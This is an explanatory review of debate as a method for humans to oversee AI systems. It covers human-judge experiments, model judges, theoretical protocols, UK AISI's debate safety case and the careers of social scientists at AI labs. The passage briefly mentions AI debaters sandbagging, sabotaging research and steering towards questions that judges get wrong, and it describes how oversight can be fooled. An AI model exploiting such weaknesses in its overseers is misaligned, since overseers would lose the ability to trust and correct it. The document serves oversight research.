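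Before the debates, skeptical judges were almost as accurate as mainstream ones (62.0% against 64.2%). Someone's opinion of vaccines is a weak guide to whether they know that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. Comparing the two groups is therefore a poor way to find out how debate affects judges who start out wrong.

Sorting the sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right is more informative, and the published figures make this possible. Almost all of debate's advantage over consultation came from judges who started out right. Among those judges, 15% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 31% after a consultation. Among judges who started out wrong, 45% switched to the right answer after a debate and 46% after a consultation.

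Consultancy corrected so many mistakes because judges tended to believe the consultant. When the consultant argued for the truth, 75% of mistaken judges accepted it, but 51% of judges who were right gave in when the consultant argued for a falsehood.

The debates had more practised and probably better judges than the consultations, which weakens the comparison between the two. All 68 judges did the consultations first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges' accuracy was similar before debates and consultations, but the selected judges may have been better at learning from arguments, which could account for part of the ten points.

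### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know only vaguely, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft, and avoided subjects on which people have firm opinions. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, along with ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false. For example, people who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft are more likely to accept the false statement that the United States gave up on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s because it was not viable. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights. Participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs about two-thirds of the time.

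The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, sometimes by removing responses at random. Participants chose one of the two specific statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended them, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single consultant instead.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
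|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related subject | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the 16-point gain in the second row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). That group also started unusually low, choosing the right statement 41% of the time, when people who know nothing about a subject should be right about half of the time. If the low start was bad luck, part of the gain is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low score to be followed by a more ordinary one even without any intervention. The consultancy group's results can't be used to estimate the size of this effect, because that group started at 51%.

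The two groups in the bottom rows provide a check, because they read debates of the same kind and answered again before discussing anything. Together with the original 92 people, they make 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A drift back towards 50% would explain at most one or two of those ten percentage points. Of the judges who changed their answers, 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a split that would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Debate therefore probably helped these judges, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

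Sorting people by their first answer gives a pattern much like the one in the COVID-19 experiment:

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Technology, debate (all 324 people) | 35% | 16% |
| Technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

The percentages in the last row are rough because each is based on only about 40 people. But neither study suggests that debate is especially good at overcoming false beliefs. An honest adviser also corrects many people, but a dishonest one misleads about as many. Hearing both sides seems to make people more selective about when they change their minds.

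People with a false general belief most needed correcting, but they were still wrong more often than not. They improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct in the main debate condition, and their best result in any condition where people answered individually was 48.0%. These groups were small, and none of their gains was statistically significant on its own.

People became more confident whether or not they became more accurate. Among those who talked to a consultant, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, average confidence rose from 58% to 68%. High confidence was still a useful signal, since people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time.

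### Related questions, votes and discussion

If debate had corrected the underlying false belief, people should also have done better on related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answer a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked about an accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing.

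The researchers noted that this score was almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question, and took this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The comparison is too imprecise to support that, because the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined people's verdicts. They did this afterward, by sorting the individual answers of 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each answer by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two groups after the debate.

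The improvement of almost 20 points overstates the benefit of voting. After a debate, individuals were right 58.6% of the time. If three such people vote independently, then by Condorcet's jury theorem the majority is right about 63% of the time, which is very close to the observed result. Voting therefore added about four points to the final accuracy. The rest of the apparent gain came from the debates and from the low starting accuracy, which voting lowers further. The votes also reuse the same people's answers, so they are not separate evidence that debate works.

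Discussing the debate in groups of two to four people for three to ten minutes did not help. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose by five points. The students who solved the card puzzle together could show each other why the 7 mattered, but someone who has read 600 words about fusion has no comparable way to prove a point to the rest of the group.

### When judges know which answer the AI prefers

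Both studies assigned AI systems to argue for answers, so judges could not learn anything from which side a system took. In practice, supervisors will often know what answer the system they are checking has given and may reasonably expect it to be right. *Confirmation bias* examined this situation. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language.

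In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each, then chatted with the AI system and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by always copying the system's original answers, because it had got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong when the researchers asked it directly. Only 72 of the 192 people answered that question correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the system had switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer from information it gave them.

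Half the participants first read an argument for each answer, which amounts to a debate without replies. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants were more often right when the AI system was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, though Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar result with language models as judges.

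The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read the AI system's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI system. The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

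Participants became more confident in the AI system's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was still true of the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Recchia and colleagues suspected that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the questions that an AI system gets wrong may also be those on which a quick web search misleads people. Separating the two explanations would have required a large group to research the same questions without seeing an AI answer, and only ten people did this.

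Those ten were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI system's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation among the ten was 12 points, compared with 4 among people who saw the answers without a list of suggestions. Seeing the AI system's answers seems to have moved almost everybody's score towards the system's own 75%, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest.

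Recchia and colleagues also found a less encouraging explanation for part of Bowman and colleagues' result that people with an assistant outperform both unaided people and the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the AI system does not. It would not explain the results on the story questions, where people could search the text.

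Debate cannot prevent a judge from deferring to the AI system if the judge can guess the system's own answer. A person checking whether a highly capable system is safe may assume that it is, partly because it has been right about so much else. None of the three studies included a full debate in which the judge knew the system's own answer.

### Why model judges gave conflicting results

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgements from language models. The models needed no debate to do well, because they had probably read about these technologies in training. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt, the results were:

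| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models were still far more accurate than people after a debate, but mainly because they started with more knowledge.

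When the researchers assigned models a general belief, the models stuck to it more rigidly than the people they stood in for. Their specific answers matched the assigned belief, true or false, 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, whereas consultancy pulled it towards the middle. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false.

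Panels of models had similar trouble. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and a copy that disagreed with the other two switched to their answer more than half of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, each with a different persona. The experiment cannot separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven had no clear effect.

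Rahman and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about model judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge. With these personas, it judged correctly about 78% of the time after a debate, compared with 70% for both people and GPT-4o without a persona. They suggested that such judges could help supervise advanced AI systems.

The two teams assigned beliefs differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In the COVID-19 study, a persona might include distrust of vaccines, but GPT-4o could still use information from its training about antibodies or droplets. In the technology study, the assigned belief usually implied a wrong answer to the question itself, which a model following its instructions would give. The COVID-19 debaters could also cite web pages that the judge had not seen, while the technology debaters had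 no such sources. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when the judge has to abandon a belief. None of this explains why GPT-4o was more accurate with a persona than without one.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o and people agreed when judging the same debates. With a persona, the model agreed with the matching person 66% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Without a persona, it agreed with people 68% of the time, compared with the 58% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. In debates, the personas made the model more accurate but didn't make its judgments more like those of the people it was imitating. In consultations, they raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

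### Debaters who know what the judge believes

Rahman and colleagues ran a mild test of whether debaters can exploit a judge's beliefs. They described the persona of a model judge to both debaters and told them to use it to their advantage. The judge was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters knew nothing about the persona, so there was no sign of harm. But the honest debater could use the information too.

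Neither team tried this with people. The debaters in the human experiments did not know what their judge believed and could not learn from earlier verdicts which false beliefs were common.

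## Human judgement as a named gap in debate theory, 2023 to 2026

The original theory of debate assumed a judge who never makes a mistake. Between 2023 and 2026, theorists found ways to ask people far fewer questions, and ways for an honest debater to beat some obfuscated arguments. But most of their guarantees still assume that people's answers are correct, and each answer matters more when a debate uses fewer of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made "good human input" an explicit condition of its safety argument in 2025, and has since offered funding to cognitive scientists to study it.

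### Asking people only a few questions

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for tasks where human judgement is expensive. Their example is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read every long contract in full would make training far too expensive.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work in a form that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and either accepts it or points to one step that he thinks is wrong. A person then checks only that step, whether the work has a hundred steps or a million. Arguing for the right answer also takes the honest debater little more computation than finding it.

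People often disagree, so in another version Alice predicts how they will split. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She estimates that 75% of people would agree with her about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

In this version, the number of human answers depends on K, which measures how much small errors in the estimates can change the conclusion. The number does not grow with the length of the work, but with the published protocol's constants and a K of 1, the judge would still need about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Proofs of this kind often use much larger constants than a practical system would need. A poll of 100 people would measure the share to within about nine percentage points.

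The method has two important limits. Alice has to write out the whole argument, which excludes problems where it would be too long. The theory also defines the right answer by what people say, so if most raters wrongly believe that the caffeine study is flawed, Alice does best by predicting their mistake.

### Estimating where a mistake might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that follow a single path through a long argument. These debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments because Bob loses if he can't find Alice's mistake. Under the new rules, he only has to estimate how likely each part of her argument is to be true:

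1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the answer is to be "yes."
2. Alice supports her answer with a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for those claims.
4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. Alice splits that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person judges the last claim.

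Alice earns points if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob late in the debate more than recovers her earlier losses.

Alice might argue dishonestly that a huge number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Bob no longer needs to find the factor; he says that the number is not prime, but gives each claim about a range a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is only ten points too low, and she gains very little by pointing this out. If she splits that range into ten again, his error shrinks to about one point.

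But a dishonest Bob can use the same defence against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 100 claims to be true, and all of them are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He has rejected her conclusion completely, yet the probability he gives each claim is only one percentage point too low, so Alice earns almost nothing for being right.

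Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. If the probability of each claim being wrong is at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. For the 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100. Now suppose the conclusion depends on what most published studies found, and two-thirds of them support it. To overturn that majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the supporting studies. He can't do this without giving some of them at least a 25% chance of being wrong, which is a large enough error for Alice to expose. In this case ρ is 4.

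The method therefore handles obfuscation only where an honest debater can find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such arguments in empirical science and law, where many pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but not in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate the whole proof. They suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts. If only a fragile argument exists, Alice loses even when she is honest. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because on average false arguments still lose.

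There is some tension between making arguments stable and limiting computation. Arguments are most stable when they draw on many independent pieces of evidence, but the guarantee allows Bob computation that grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims he assesses at once. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee also covers the average question rather than every one. A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

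### What no debate can do with a judge it knows nothing about

Li and colleagues improved on these rules in October 2026. In their version, Bob doesn't estimate anything. He either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims to dispute further.

Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are wrong. If Bob checks one at random, he has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the conclusion, only one of her claims has to be wrong, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. He would then object that her argument is too fragile.

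If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of three levels, a single debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. About 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. Checking every branch of the same argument would mean examining 99³ final claims, or almost a million. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

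Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on these problems while treating human judgement as a black box, where the debaters and the judge can ask for human answers but have no information about how people reach them. Li and colleagues concluded that further progress requires relaxing this assumption. This is a mathematical reason to study how people judge, although it does not guarantee that psychologists will find a useful pattern.

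*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed that a single AI system can prove its answer to a weak judge, without an opponent, in two situations. In the first, human answers follow a simple kind of algebraic formula, which seems unlikely for most questions of judgement. In the second, the conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong, so the judge can check just a sample of them. If the conclusion can withstand errors in 1% of the answers, the judge needs to check on the order of hundreds.

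Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Majority voting helps much less when people share a misconception.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined a direct measure of the judge's workload, called debate query complexity. It is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

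Their main method resembles the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, then checks the step's result against its two inputs. This takes at most

log₂(number of steps) + 3

bits. For a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find out where to look and three more to check the step. A computation ten times as long adds only three or four bits.

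Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the workload grows this slowly for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They estimated that an input of a million bits requires only about 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that is close to the minimum, and harder problems can take more. If a computer would need a trillion steps to check the debate, the formula gives 43 queries, and 43 bits is still very little to read.

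This result is less relevant to human time than the paper's title suggests, because it counts bits rather than the time a judgement takes. Comparing three bits takes a moment, while deciding whether a study has a serious flaw might take an expert all afternoon. The model also contains no human opinions. The judge applies a known rule, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how questions about human values would change the count. Since the verdict depends on a single step, a judge who gets that step wrong, like the one who believed that 15 was prime, gets the whole debate wrong.

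### Human input in AISI's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, UK AISI published a sketch of one for an AI system trained through debate to do AI research inside a company. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. AISI made four main claims about this arrangement:

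| Claim | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | Further training brings little improvement | A model might deliberately avoid trying some winning strategies, and nobody knows how to rule this out |
| Debaters who play well nearly always answer correctly | A proof about the rules, plus evidence about human judges | Obfuscated arguments, unstable arguments and poor human input |
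| The system stays this accurate in use | Training continues while the system is in use | This suits only settings where a few mistakes do little damage |
| The remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm | Isolation, regular resets and repeated checks of each paper | Subtle sabotage might build up over time |

Good human input is part of the second claim. AISI compares debate with a hypothetical process that explores every branch of argument and asks human judges the question at the end of each. Running that process would take far too much work, and debate is supposed to reach the same answers with much less. If people misjudge those questions, however, the full process gives wrong answers, and a debate that imitates it perfectly will repeat them.

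In practice, a model trained to imitate people would judge most debates, so the developer would have to show that people's systematic errors are limited and that the model copies their judgements accurately. AISI expected random errors to average out during training.

AISI proposed gathering evidence about people through trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where experimenters can check the answers. It acknowledged that people may judge worse in subjects where nobody can check the answers, that they may have biases researchers don't know about, and that nobody knows how small the errors need to be. AISI expected good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

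AISI would accept a research paper only if it passed every one of several debates, but repeating the debate does little to counter a bias that the human judges share.

AISI tried to make the requirement easier to meet by excluding questions about values, expecting people to be less biased about AI research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives reasons to doubt that expectation, even though three of its four authors also wrote the safety case sketch. It argues that many tasks in AI safety research lack clear standards and that people make systematic errors when judging them. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike the human ones reviewers have learned to look for.

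AISI hoped that better tools and a better choice of judges would help. Instructions about how to reason may not be enough. Liu and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their verdicts in the detective-story debates and found that those who relied on physical evidence were right more often. But no type of reasoning protected people from the rhetorical tricks. The groups were small, so these findings are tentative.

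### Allowing for a small share of wrong answers

About a week after the safety case sketch, Irving proposed a weaker assumption in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Instead of assuming that people have no systematic biases, designers would assume that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, without knowing which ones.

Irving's proposed rule lets Bob overrule human answers, but only on a fraction ε of questions. Alice can win only if her argument holds up whichever answers he overrules. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice needs people to confirm all five steps of an argument, Bob overrules one and wins. If she needs a majority of 31 separate observations, and people would confirm all 31, Bob would have to overrule 16, so she wins. As with stability, the rule favours arguments that have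 more evidence than they need.

Deciding which questions to count when measuring judges' error rate is difficult. A low error rate on ordinary questions provides almost no protection against judge hacking, because trained debaters can steer towards the questions judges get wrong.

Wei Dai noted in a comment on the post that counting every possible question also creates a problem for the honest side. Dai's example was whether computer programs ever stop running, but the same problem arises with everyday subjects. Questions about floating ice make up far less than 1% of everything people could be asked, so if Bob sees the topic before choosing which answers to overrule, he can overrule every human answer about it. Alice then can't win a debate about floating ice unless she can prove her case without human judgement.

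Designers could instead count only the questions that trained debates end in, which they can find by running the debaters. But they would then be assuming that people make few mistakes on questions that skilled opponents have chosen, which is much harder to believe without testing. The test would need human judges and debaters trained to beat them. Irving wrote that assumptions about people should be plausible to begin with, testable by experiment and useful in a proof, so theorists and cognitive scientists would have to develop them together.

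### When a person carries out a check wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) is about a person questioning a single AI system, as in consultancy. Unlike most debate theory, it treats the correct answer as independent of the person, who may make a mistake while checking it.

In its main example, an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and checks it against fixed records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

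Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the organiser carries out 98% of checks correctly. A false claim then passes any one check at most 52% of the time, and survives ten checks at most 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.14%, of the time. If the AI system always answers adequately, the organiser accepts a true claim at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the time. If the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly, false claims could survive up to about 0.6% of the time, and true claims might be accepted as little as about 35% of the time.

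In this example, careless checking mostly causes people to reject good work. With more checks, a person would catch more false claims but also reject more good work, especially once tired. Splitting the work into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to offset the larger number of checks. The simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* used a language model in place of the person, so they cannot show how often people make these mistakes. The method also needs checks with a known chance of exposing an error, which a schedule provides but a research plan usually does not.

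### AISI's cognitive science programme

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It had more than £15 million in backing and offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its seven-member advisory board included Marcelo Mattar, an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University.

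AISI treats human supervision as a design problem: given people's limitations, how should developers collect and combine their judgements so that training still produces good behaviour? The questions it wants researchers to answer include:

- whether people judge better after discussing their preferences or pooling their answers
- whether people ask an AI system the questions that would tell them most
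- whether people ignore advice from weaker AI systems or follow it too readily
- whether AI systems show signs of being untrustworthy that a non-expert could learn to use, as a human expert's tone sometimes does.

AISI also listed prover-estimator debate as untested and suggested experiments in which people play the roles. It asked for experiments on whether small changes to a debate's inputs produce large changes in its outcome, which would help show whether the stability condition holds in practice.

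Other questions concern people who audit AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An auditor may read a long stream of work with very few failures, which makes it hard to stay alert for them. The auditor may also be unfamiliar with the code under review, or lack permission to see confidential parts of it.

Carro and colleagues have tested votes and group discussion, but they did not use debaters trained against the judges, so their results do not provide the error rate that the theory requires.

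Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, extend the argument beyond debate. The authors include Irving and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. They point out that developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to supervising finished systems, and they identify five bottlenecks:

- **Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** People's answers depend on their biases and on the circumstances in which someone asks.
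- **Plural and contested values.** People disagree about what they want AI systems to do.
- **Limited attention and throughput.** AI systems produce more work than people can watch carefully.
- **Limited counterfactual reasoning.** People struggle to work out what would have happened if a system had acted differently.
- **Expertise-limited verification.** People can't always check work that requires more knowledge than they have.

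Debate mainly addresses the last of these. The results on query complexity also help somewhat with limited attention, but debate theory offers little guidance on whose values should count when people disagree.

The plans for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 conference were similarly broad. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues described the half-day event as "a call to arms" and wrote that cognitive science had so far played only a limited role in developing leading AI systems. They planned six talks and a discussion of which experiments would help most. They linked five talks to what AI systems should aim for, but only three to how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and two to what human feedback measures.

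### How the requests have changed since 2019

Irving and Askell's original questions were mostly about whether people could judge debates well and how to help them improve. AISI still asks many of these questions, but theory has made some more precise and added new ones.

| Subject | Irving and Askell in 2019 | AISI and debate theory since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well do people judge debates? | How often are people wrong about the questions that trained debaters choose? |
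| Good judges | Can researchers find or train "superjudges"? | Should training give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy? |
| Groups | Do voting, discussion and peer review help? | Do pooling answers and discussion help, including when people weight answers by confidence? |
| Rules of debate | Should debaters avoid emotional language? | Do small changes in the inputs alter the outcome, and should debaters be able to block questions that people judge badly? |
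| Help from AI | The debaters' arguments | Debaters' arguments and advice from weaker AI systems |
| Amount of human work | Possibly millions of judgements for training | As few judgements as possible for each debate |

AISI's list does not include the question, raised in 2019, of whether people who judge well in one subject will also judge well in another. That question still matters because the safety case relies on tests in subjects with known answers to predict how people will judge in subjects without them.

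The most practical change is that theorists can now tell experimenters what to measure. Irving and Askell could not give units for their threshold of judging ability, but a theorist can now ask for an error rate on a particular set of questions, and for the largest error rate an argument can withstand. For example, an experimenter who found that people err 3% of the time could tell a designer that a debate built to tolerate a 1% error rate is unsafe.

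## Where social scientists hired by AI organisations ended up working

In February 2019, OpenAI advertised for researchers who could run experiments on people. Social scientists have since found work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, but most of their published research is about how AI affects its users, such as whether a chatbot can change their politics or make them lonelier. Much less of it is about whether people can tell when an AI system is wrong. Theorists now want to know how often people misjudge the questions that trained debaters choose, and measuring this requires someone who can run experiments on people.

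### The 2019 hiring notice

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it also advertised for full-time researchers to run the proposed experiments. OpenAI said the work would not need a background in machine learning, and welcomed applicants from experimental and social psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, and from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law.

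OpenAI researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and they kept meeting the organisers afterwards. While writing *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell also consulted social scientists, including Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research had inspired "superjudges," and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Irving and Askell wrote that their "lack of experience outside of ML" (machine learning) kept them from specifying all the experiments the field required.

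OpenAI does not seem to have announced whom it hired through the notice. The best evidence is the team that ran the physics debates later that year. Barnes and colleagues list four main researchers, of whom only Long Ouyang came from experimental psychology. It is unclear whether the notice played any part in Ouyang's arrival.

### A psychologist on the debate team

Ouyang's earlier research was close to what Irving and Askell had asked for. Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, all then in Stanford's psychology department, wrote software that chooses which experiment to run (*Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, 2016). A researcher describes the competing theories and the possible experiments, and the program finds the experiment that should best distinguish the theories.

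One of their examples is about how people predict coin flips. In one theory, people assume that every coin is fair. In the other, they think the coin may be biased and learn the bias from what they see. Showing someone two heads followed by two tails is useless, because both theories predict that the person will call heads half of the time. After four heads, the first theory still predicts one half, but the second predicts (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 5/6. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that the theories are equally likely. If one participant then calls heads, the probability of the second theory rises to

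(5/6) / (5/6 + 1/2) = 62.5%

and if the participant calls tails, it falls to 25%. Either answer is informative.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the program by randomly assigning 351 people to one of the 16 possible sequences of four coin flips. The program predicted how informative each sequence would be, and its predictions had a correlation of at least 0.857 with the results. They also examined an experiment on how people learn categories, which psychologists had repeated many times. The program predicted that the best of 933 possible versions would be about 2.5 times as informative as the one everybody had used.

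The same approach could help choose questions for debate experiments. To test whether judges believe whoever sounds more confident or whoever has better quotations, researchers would run debates where the more confident side has the worse quotations.

Another of Ouyang's projects, funded by an AI safety grant, studied what people infer from things left unsaid. Davey (2017), in *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*, describes an experiment in which participants have to work out a rule from the examples A, AAA and AAAAA. "Any number of As" fits, but people tend to conclude that the number must be odd, because they assume somebody chose the examples to be helpful. If the rule allowed any number and the examples were random, all three would be odd only about one time in eight. Debate judges need the same skill to interpret a debater's silence.

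The team included a psychologist but dropped the conventional experiment it had planned. Hiring the right people is therefore not enough if the project has no use yet for a controlled study.

Ouyang then moved to preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied human feedback training to GPT-3, the method it later adapted for ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The work used human supervision on a far larger scale than any debate experiment.

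### Where the others went

The table includes Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought's experiments, because Stuhlmüller had the other relevant background.

| Person | Training or earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Computer science | Scalable alignment at DeepMind, then Chief Scientist of AISI |
| Amanda Askell | Philosophy | The character of Anthropic's Claude models |
| Elizabeth Barnes | Research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist | Founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do |
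| Paul Christiano | Theoretical computer science | US government AI testing, then the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Long Ouyang | Psychology | Preference data at OpenAI |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Cognitive science | Elicit, the research assistant that began at Ought |

Neither author of the call was an experimental social scientist. The Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Amanda Askell*, describes Askell's doctoral thesis on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that affect infinitely many people. At OpenAI, Askell worked on ethics and policy as well as debate. At Anthropic, Askell later led the work on Claude's character and was the main author of the constitution that the company published for its models in January 2026. Deciding what values and manner a model should have depends on judgements about people, but the methods used are mostly those of philosophy.

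Barnes was still working on debate at OpenAI when she appeared on the podcast AXRP in April 2021, but later turned to measuring AI systems' abilities. Christiano worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he also sits on the safety and security committee. Irving stayed closest to the original question, and wrote in a comment about prover-estimator debate that he still hoped to see more experiments with human participants.

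Ouyang and Stuhlmüller had both been graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in the CoCoLab, a Stanford laboratory run by the psychologist Noah Goodman. Its alumni list also includes Michael Henry Tessler, who later worked at Google DeepMind, and Jesse Mu, who joined Anthropic. By April 2025, Goodman held a post at Google DeepMind as well as the Stanford professorship, according to SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025), a conference biography. AI organisations do hire from this part of psychology, which builds computer models of how people think. Its graduates can usually program, and many can do machine learning research that involves no experiments on people.

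People with the same training can also study AI systems in place of human participants, as Andrew Lampinen's career shows. Lampinen studied how people learn new things quickly for a Stanford doctorate, then worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Stanford Psychology Podcast's *Andrew Lampinen* describes research on how complex behaviour emerges from the experiences of models as well as people.

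### Persuasion and emotional reliance

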